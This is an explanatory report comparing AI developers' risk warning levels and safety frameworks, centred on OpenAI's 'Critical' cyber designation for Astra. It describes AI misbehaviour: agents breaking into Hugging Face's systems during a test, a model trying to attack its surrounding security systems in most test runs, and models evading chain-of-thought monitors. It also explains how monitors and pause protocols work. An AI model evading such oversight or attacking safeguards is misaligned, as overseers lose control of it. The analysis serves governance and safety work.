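# Standardised Warning Levels for AI Risks and Their Comparability Across Developers

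## What is a graded warning level for AI?

A warning level for artificial intelligence (AI) is a named step on an ordered scale, such as "High" or "Critical", that an assessor assigns to a model, a deployment, a flaw or a situation to show how dangerous it is. Most warning levels for AI models today come from the companies that build the models. The leading developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a recent product of such a framework, announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top step of OpenAI's scale and one it had never assigned before.

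The label "Critical" is little help to someone who wants to know whether Astra is more dangerous than a competitor's model. OpenAI wrote the scale, chose the tests and graded the result, and its competitors do the same with their own scales. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a policy institute in Boston, complained in September 2026 that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its "Critical" corresponds to any other developer's level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) had described in July how outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, and to compare what different companies require once it has.

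### Hazard, capability and risk

Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Given the code of a web browser, it finds a flaw that could let an attacker take over a computer. With more effort, it writes an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do this. Finding flaws and writing exploits are capabilities, meaning things the model can do. Browser makers want these capabilities because they can repair a flaw once they know about it. They are also a hazard, or a possible source of harm, because criminals can use them too.

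Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A listed software flaw harms someone only if an attacker turns it into an exploit, reaches an unpatched computer and does damage there, and any of these steps can fail. For this reason, OpenAI's first scale, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), leaves the discovery of flaws out of its lowest cybersecurity level. OpenAI argued that the harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target.

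One way to put a number on risk is expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it could happen. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each route of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up what remains across all the routes. Take some invented figures. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, succeed in 2 per cent of them and cost the victim $100,000 each time, so the expected harm is $2 million. With the flaw-finding model they make 1,500 attempts and succeed in 4 per cent, which brings the total to $6 million, and the model accounts for the extra $4 million. What criminals can do with the model beyond what their other tools allow is its uplift, and those other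 tools are the baseline.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. A developer can vet its customers, filter their requests, monitor what the model does, and protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone who copies it run the model. Anterola and colleagues account for the release condition (who can use the model, and how) by applying a multiplier to the AI-enabled harm. They set the multiplier at 1 for public access through the developer's own servers. Restricted access gets a lower multiplier, and freely downloadable weights can get a higher one, because users can remove the safety layers. If vetting reduced the multiplier to a quarter, the $4 million in the example would fall to $1 million, even though the model would be just as good at finding flaws. Anterola and colleagues offer their multipliers as illustrations and acknowledge that the evidence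 for them is weaker than for any other part of the method.

A warning level is the range between one threshold on a scale and the next. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting security flaws without human help. A risk threshold depends on the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm. For example, a developer might rule that the chance of cybercriminals using its model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but developers have mostly used capability thresholds. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to practicality, since a capability test is fairly simple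 to run and doesn't require an uncertain estimate of real-world effects.

### Four meanings of "High"

People use graded levels for at least four different things, and they often use the same words for all of them.

OpenAI's current scale grades capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Placing a filter in front of the flaw-finding model would not change its grade. OpenAI may still release such a model once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is how Astra could be "Critical" on 1 September and on sale soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as the most capable model the company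 has broadly deployed. OpenAI based its case for release on the safeguards. It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, and a refusal rate does not measure the probability of harm.

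A level can also grade the risk of a deployment with its safeguards counted. OpenAI's 2023 scale attempted this using the same labels, with assessors scoring each model as "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Critical" both before and after mitigations. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigations was "Medium" or lower. The release rule has changed less than the meaning of the label, which now describes capability. A model that was good at finding security flaws but well safeguarded would have been released with a final score of "Medium" in 2023, and would be released as "High" today. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* calls this capability level a risk level, an understandable mistake because OpenAI once used "High" that way. The meaning may change again, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026,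 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Security specialists also grade the severity of individual flaws. To test Astra, OpenAI collected 20 recently disclosed "high-severity" flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. "High" describes how much damage a flaw would allow, not the ability of whoever finds it, since even a mediocre model may find a severe flaw by chance. People could grade weaknesses in AI systems the same way, and OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating for jailbreaks. People can also grade the severity of events, such as break-ins. That grade need not include a probability, because the event has already happened, whereas the risk of a deployment depends on how likely harm is.

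In its broadest use, a warning level describes the general state of threat, as a government's national terrorism level does. A "High" level would mean that attackers are active, capable tools are easy to get and defenders are slow with repairs. It would not apply to any single model. Caputo and colleagues come close to this idea when they point out that research tends to examine companies one at a time, while society bears the risk from all of them together. Ten developers might each release a flaw-finding model whose added risk looks tolerable, but the combined risk might not be tolerable. No developer is well placed to assess the combined risk, and Caputo and colleagues want public bodies such as AI safety institutes to supply information about the wider threat.

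### From the first scales to the Seoul commitments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, first suggested that developers tie their precautions to their models' growing abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first major company to publish such a policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. The company modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously.

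In a footnote, Anthropic explained that an ASL is primarily a set of safety measures, and only colloquially a property of a model. "ASL-3" therefore refers to the precautions a model needs, whereas OpenAI's "High" refers to what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the analogy with laboratories, which is that the highest biosafety levels deal with germs that already exist, while the upper ASLs would deal with systems nobody had built. So the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It also measured each level against a baseline, so a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences in the outside world improved. Anthropic excluded rival models from that baseline, arguing that another company's dangerous product would not justify releasing its own.

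OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the four-step scale described above, and described its estimates of where the steps should fall as speculative. By the end of that year, two leading developers had scales that differed in name, number of steps and what they graded.

Governments then tried to spread the practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to state the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The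 next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the summit but did not sign that statement.

The companies' pledge was voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked at the time for thresholds that are "interoperable", but companies have not adopted them. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve company policies it catalogued in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied.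 A company that adopted every peer's best practice would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

### Shared words, shared measurement, shared consequences

Developers could standardise their levels to different degrees, and each degree would give an outsider something different.

If developers agreed only on the names and definitions of warning levels, an outsider could compare two frameworks, see whether "High" refers to a model's capability or to the risk of deploying it, and notice when a company has left out a category of danger. The outsider still could not conclude that two "High" models are alike, because one developer might test its model for a week on real browser flaws with good tools, while another might rely on a written quiz.

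Developers could close much of that gap by running the same tests under the same conditions and applying the same rule for turning results into a level. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance written for an earlier summit, contains a good standard for this: a threshold should rest on observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. An outsider could then rank models from different companies, repeat a test and dispute a grade. However, the UK government doubted that any fixed set of tests could reliably detect every risk, and advised developers to weigh forecasts and unexpected findings as well. This would take some judgement, so assessors could still disagree even if they used all the same tests.

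With shared consequences, a given level triggers the same minimum duties for every developer. "High" might require outside testing before release, vetted users and a set standard of protection for the weights. An outsider could predict what a company must do next and object if it doesn't. If the duties had legal force, a regulator could penalise breaches. Anterola and colleagues propose what they call harmonisation, in which all developers accept a shared way of measuring and a common floor, a minimum trigger point that each may make stricter for itself. They expect this to allow comparison and audits immediately, and enforcement later if governments create a body with the power to inspect and punish.

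These degrees need not be reached in order. The Seoul signatories agreed on a consequence, which is to stop when the risk becomes intolerable, but not on how to measure the risk or what level counts as intolerable. A company that sets its threshold high enough can therefore keep the promise without ever having to stop.

### Who would use a comparable level

Regulators would use a graded warning level to decide which models fall under a legal duty and which companies to inspect first. They cannot simply borrow developers' current scales. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI builds its levels around severe harm, which starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.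 The company says that its safeguards also address smaller harms, but a model could meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk well before it reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Customers have to decide whether to use a model and under what restrictions, and they do not all need the same kind of grade. A bank choosing an AI assistant for its staff cares mostly about the risk of the deployed product. Its security team, choosing a model to search the bank's software for flaws, cares about capability and might reasonably prefer a model marked "High" for capability.

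Rival developers have to decide whether to keep up an expensive precaution. Google DeepMind states in its framework that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one company adopts a weaker trigger, or one that nobody can check, and the others come under pressure to match it. A comparable level would let a cautious developer see whether a competitor with an equally capable model was taking equal care.

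The public has fewer direct decisions to make, mainly how much risk to accept and whom to hold responsible. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help people judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. People can hardly do this while each company assesses itself on its own scale. Caputo and colleagues regard where to set the levels as a political question, which companies were answering for themselves in the absence of regulation.

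## What levels do developers use now?

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The others are Magic, which builds coding models, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu.ai had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August.

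### What the twelve policies share

METR looked for nine elements and counted how many policies contained each one.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to prevent misuse after release | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
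| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

METR found all nine elements in the policies of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The count makes the policies look more alike than they are, because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strong it was. Magic counts as having thresholds, just as OpenAI does, although it calls its capability levels "high-level, illustrative" and promises detailed tests later. The count is also dated, because Anthropic, which METR credited with conditions for halting, has since dropped its pledge to pause.

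The last row, on elicitation, is the most troubling for anyone comparing levels. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's best performance. Five companies make no commitment to it, including xAI, which relies on benchmark scores more than most. Without that commitment, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the company didn't try very hard.

### How the main developers draw their lines

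In version 2.2 of its policy, the one METR examined, Anthropic paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. The thresholds determined when the company had to strengthen its protections, and the safeguards set the standard those protections had to meet. The AI Safety Levels refer to the safeguards, while the thresholds had separate names, such as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. METR listed cyber operations among the risks that version 2.2 covered, but as of July 2026 the policy that replaced it set no cyber threshold.

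OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

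OpenAI applies these two levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies for a level only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Several dangers do not meet these criteria and remain research topics without levels, including nuclear and radiological weapons, models that copy themselves, and models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on model behaviour, limits on political use, and investigations of misuse.

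OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger in the outside world has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. A "High" grade may therefore carry lighter requirements one year than it did the year before, depending on what other companies have done.

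Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need for that to happen. Version 3.0 of its framework has levels for misuse, for machine learning research, and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Meta starts from scenarios that could end in catastrophe. Its "moderate" and "high" thresholds depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario. A model reaches "critical" if it would uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta promises to stop development if it cannot mitigate that risk. Microsoft grades each capability as low, medium, high or critical, and describes these levels in words because it considers the science too young for anything more rigid. Amazon applies safeguards once a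 model crosses one of its Critical Capability Thresholds. xAI prefers numerical thresholds and divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control, though it describes these as procedures that it "may utilize".

The word "critical" can mislead anyone comparing these frameworks. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft use it for their highest level. Google DeepMind and Amazon use it in the name of every threshold, including thresholds that OpenAI would place at "High".

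The table below shows the frameworks as of December 2025. "Covered" means METR lists the risk among those a policy addresses, and a dash means it does not.

| | Anthropic (v2.2) | OpenAI (v2) | Google DeepMind (v3.0) | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | CBRN-3: helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons. CBRN-4: helps state programmes | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones, or makes a threat unaided | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources, adding severe expected harm | Three outcomes, from known medium-impact weapons to new high-impact ones | Four steps. Critical: opens known weapons to low-skilled actors, or helps experts make highly dangerous new ones | One threshold: guides malicious actors towards weapons | Covered |
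| **Cyber** | Covered | High: automates attacks on reasonably defended targets. Critical: automates attacks on hardened ones | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Automated AI research** | Covered | High and Critical, for self-improvement | Levels for machine learning research | — | Covered, under autonomy | Covered | — |
| **Loss of control** | — | Research topics, no level | Levels for misalignment | — | Covered in part, under autonomy | — | Covered |
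| **Required response** | Protections that meet the matching standard | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | New mitigations, with conditions for halting | Critical: stop development if mitigation fails | Mitigations according to the step, with conditions for halting | Appropriate safeguards | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release |

Loss of control over the model has the fewest entries in the table. Only Google DeepMind and xAI treat it as a separate category, whereas all seven companies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, where a person misuses the model.

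### One risk, seven wordings

Biological weapons thresholds are the easiest to compare because so many companies have written them. Each specifies who receives help from the model and what that person could then make.

The companies' levels are most similar for people with some training. METR quotes Anthropic's CBRN-3, which concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "High" concerns novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's "High" includes a "medium-skilled actor" with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. A model that gave such a person substantial help would probably reach all three levels. However, Anthropic's level requires that the model help someone create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's requires only help with creating one. A model that helped someone make a weapon but not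 deploy it could therefore be "High" at OpenAI and remain below CBRN-3.

The agreement does not extend to models that help people with no training. If a model could guide a layperson through making a known biological weapon, Microsoft would have reason to call it "Critical", its level for models that greatly lower the barriers for low-skilled actors. Under OpenAI's wording, the same model would be "High". OpenAI reserves "Critical" for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention. Helping many more people make known weapons would therefore never raise a model to OpenAI's top level.

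G42 sets a single level for models that help someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon and models that help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. Magic also puts both dangers at one level. Google DeepMind comes closest to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues favour. Its CBRN level depends on whether a model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses a similar baseline, the tools available in 2021.

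### OpenAI's second scale

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two scales, one in its *Preparedness Framework* and one in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer framework sets out how OpenAI meets its duties under California's SB-53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It grades cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks in three tiers. OpenAI presents it as applying the relevant parts of the company's existing approach.

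In cyber and biology, Tier 2 closely follows the wording of "High" and Tier 3 that of "Critical". Tier 1 covers everything below, such as a model that offers no more than public sources do, or that gives some technical help with known methods of attack. The two documents define harm very differently, however. The new framework uses roughly the same figures as the state laws on catastrophic risk, which are far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. If OpenAI had based its thresholds on the amount of harm, those in the new framework should have been noticeably lower. A model that automates nothing would be in Tier 1, even though it could plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar attack.

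The new scale fills the gap for loss of control. A Tier 2 model matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, which the new scale treats as part of loss of control and the Preparedness Framework treats as a separate category. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet.

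OpenAI also explains how it grades a model. Before release, it runs automated tests and compares the results with performance levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached one. OpenAI then adds expert testing and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people may get more out of the model later with better tools. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had reached it.

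### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was already assuming its new models could reach the "High" level in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in that category.

To meet the duties attached to "High", OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, screened traffic with automatic classifiers, and looked for misuse afterwards. It strengthened these safeguards with each launch. For GPT-5.6 it added detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and blocked more of the jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. GPT-5.6 Sol was still rated "High", even though both the models and their safeguards had changed.

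On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

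OpenAI began tightening its safeguards before the designation. It moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused any internal activity that did not meet the new standard. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. "Cannot rule out Critical" thus worked as an extra level between the two official ones and carried heavy duties, though OpenAI's scale does not include it.

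In July, agents running OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown and cited both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as reasons. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August.

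OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this more broadly as a fifth of the machine.

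OpenAI requires this monitoring in reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model "of Sol capability or higher", and for Astra whenever it uses tools. Neither condition refers to a level on the scale, so an outsider who knew only that a model was "High" could not tell whether the rule applied.

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra "Critical". The first evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from the 20 recent Chrome flaws described earlier. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained exploits to escape the protective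 sandbox and run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of an unusual capability, though it's less clear how it satisfies the definition. OpenAI's summary follows the condition about "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests it describes involve one browser and one operating system, and it doesn't say how many systems would count as "many". Another company with the same results could reasonably have stopped at "cannot rule out".

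The designation led to restrictions on release, and OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and Astra acting without permission. It refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, to deter misuse. It also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before work continues, while a task running through the programming interface ends. OpenAI also built a test in which the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models in a simulated environment without production safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often either would misbehave in normal use.

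The scales grade cyber risk and loss of control separately, but these safeguards link the two. A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning is useful only while Astra cannot reliably fool it, and the ability to fool such a monitor is part of OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control. If a later model reached that tier, part of the case for releasing a "Critical" cyber model would no longer hold, even if its cyber abilities had not changed.

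Astra's grade, "Critical", is also the highest on the scale, so a later model could be far better at attacking computers and receive the same grade. The European code of practice, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define for each risk at least one tier that the model has not reached. In OpenAI's legal framework, the highest cyber tier is Tier 3, which uses the same wording as "Critical". Unless OpenAI has added a higher tier, it appears to lack the unreached cyber tier that the code requires for Astra.

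### The rewrite

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that the company thinks the text, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building. The Hugging Face break-in shows one mismatch, since the agents did their damage in an internal test. The duties attached to "High" mostly concern release and require only "appropriate security controls" during development. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its capabilities. Any system that bases precautions on a model's level can fail in this way if the level is set too low.

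The replacement does not seem to have appeared by the start of December 2026, so the April 2025 version remains in force. OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

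By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment as access widens. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting its safety standards required more time. At each stage, reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access, whereas the published framework's "High" and "Critical" levels cover only what it can do.

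## Why can similar models receive different levels?

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, Argon matched Astra on a composite index of benchmarks and tied with it for first place on CWE-bench, a cybersecurity leaderboard. OpenAI had graded Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Google could not have given Argon a matching grade, whatever its test results, because Google has only one cyber level and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical".

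Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally dangerous, so they might deserve different levels. But even honest and careful developers could assign different levels to the same model, for any of six reasons.

### A line drawn at a capability or at an outcome

OpenAI grades a model "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. An assessor can largely determine this by observing the model at work. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an April revision of the Google DeepMind policy described above, a model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so an assessor must also estimate that harm.

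OpenAI and Google are worried about the same attacks but set their thresholds at different stages leading up to them. For example, if a model can break into small firms that are slow to update their software, with no human help, OpenAI would rate it "High" because it automates the exploitation of flaws that matter. An assessor at Google might find that most of these firms would restore their files from backups within days, and conclude that the extra harm is real but not severe enough to reach Google's level. Anterola and colleagues warn of this result, although they think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm.

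Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, shows that a model's level depends on judgment as well as ability. Its model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor had. Google found that the model had reached an "alert threshold", an early trigger for closer assessment, but did not give enough uplift to reach the critical level. An outsider would struggle to check that judgment, because Google's framework puts no figure on "severe" harm. Even Google, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, called its own estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain", since there is little historical data to base them on.

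### What the model is compared with

Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult hacking task. Five succeed with a search engine, 15 succeed with a model that anyone could download last year, and 17 succeed with a new model. The new model adds 12 successes if the baseline is the search engine, but two if the baseline is last year's model. Depending on the baseline, an assessor could fairly call the new model's uplift substantial or negligible.

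Developers use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most of the leading developers, compared its members' policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). The table combines the report's findings with the wording of OpenAI's and Google's frameworks.

| Developer | What it compares a model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology: the tools available in 2021. Self-improvement: its own researchers' productivity in 2024. Cyber: no stated baseline |
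| Google | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | The state of the world in 2023, when assessing a model before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools |

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, keeps a level's meaning the same from year to year. The Frontier Model Forum objects that the real threat changes over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company that keeps an old standard could fall behind less careful rivals.

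A moving baseline avoids both problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the hacking example, six successive models could each add two successes, raising the total from five to 17, but an assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see an increase of more than two. A careless developer can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model, after which similar models appear to add little risk.

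### Before or after safeguards

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of vetted customers, but the vetting did not affect its "Critical" rating because OpenAI rates what a model can do before safeguards.

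Meta might have graded GPT-6 Cyber differently. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) quotes version 1.1 of Meta's framework, under which a model is "Critical" only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk "in the proposed deployment context". If vetting and monitoring worked well, such a model could stay below "Critical" at Meta. The same model could become "Critical" if Meta planned to publish its weights, because Meta could then no longer control who used it.

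Meta's definitions also leave a gap. Its "High" level covers models that help with a catastrophic scenario but do not enable one. A model that enables such a scenario, but whose risk Meta can mitigate, therefore fits the literal definition of neither "High" nor "Critical". Meta would presumably grade the model with its safeguards in place and call it "High" or "Moderate", but an outsider would have to guess.

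Google makes two risk assessments. The "inherent" assessment leaves out mitigations and determines whether a model has reached a level. The "residual" assessment takes mitigations into account and determines whether Google may release the model. If every developer published both results under separate names, outsiders would at least know which one they were comparing.

### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

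Tests of dangerous capabilities often end without a clear answer, so developers need a rule for which level to assign when that happens. For most of August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" but had not yet given it that level. A developer that assigns the higher level only once it has shown the danger would have called Astra "High" in those weeks, while one that assigns the higher level until it has ruled the danger out would have called it "Critical" from the start.

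OpenAI had leaned towards caution before, when it prepared for new models to reach "High" in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest on practice systems) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. With scores rising that fast, a model that tested below the "High" threshold might well have a successor above it within months.

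Google handles the same problem with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below its critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan, but does not assign the critical level. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

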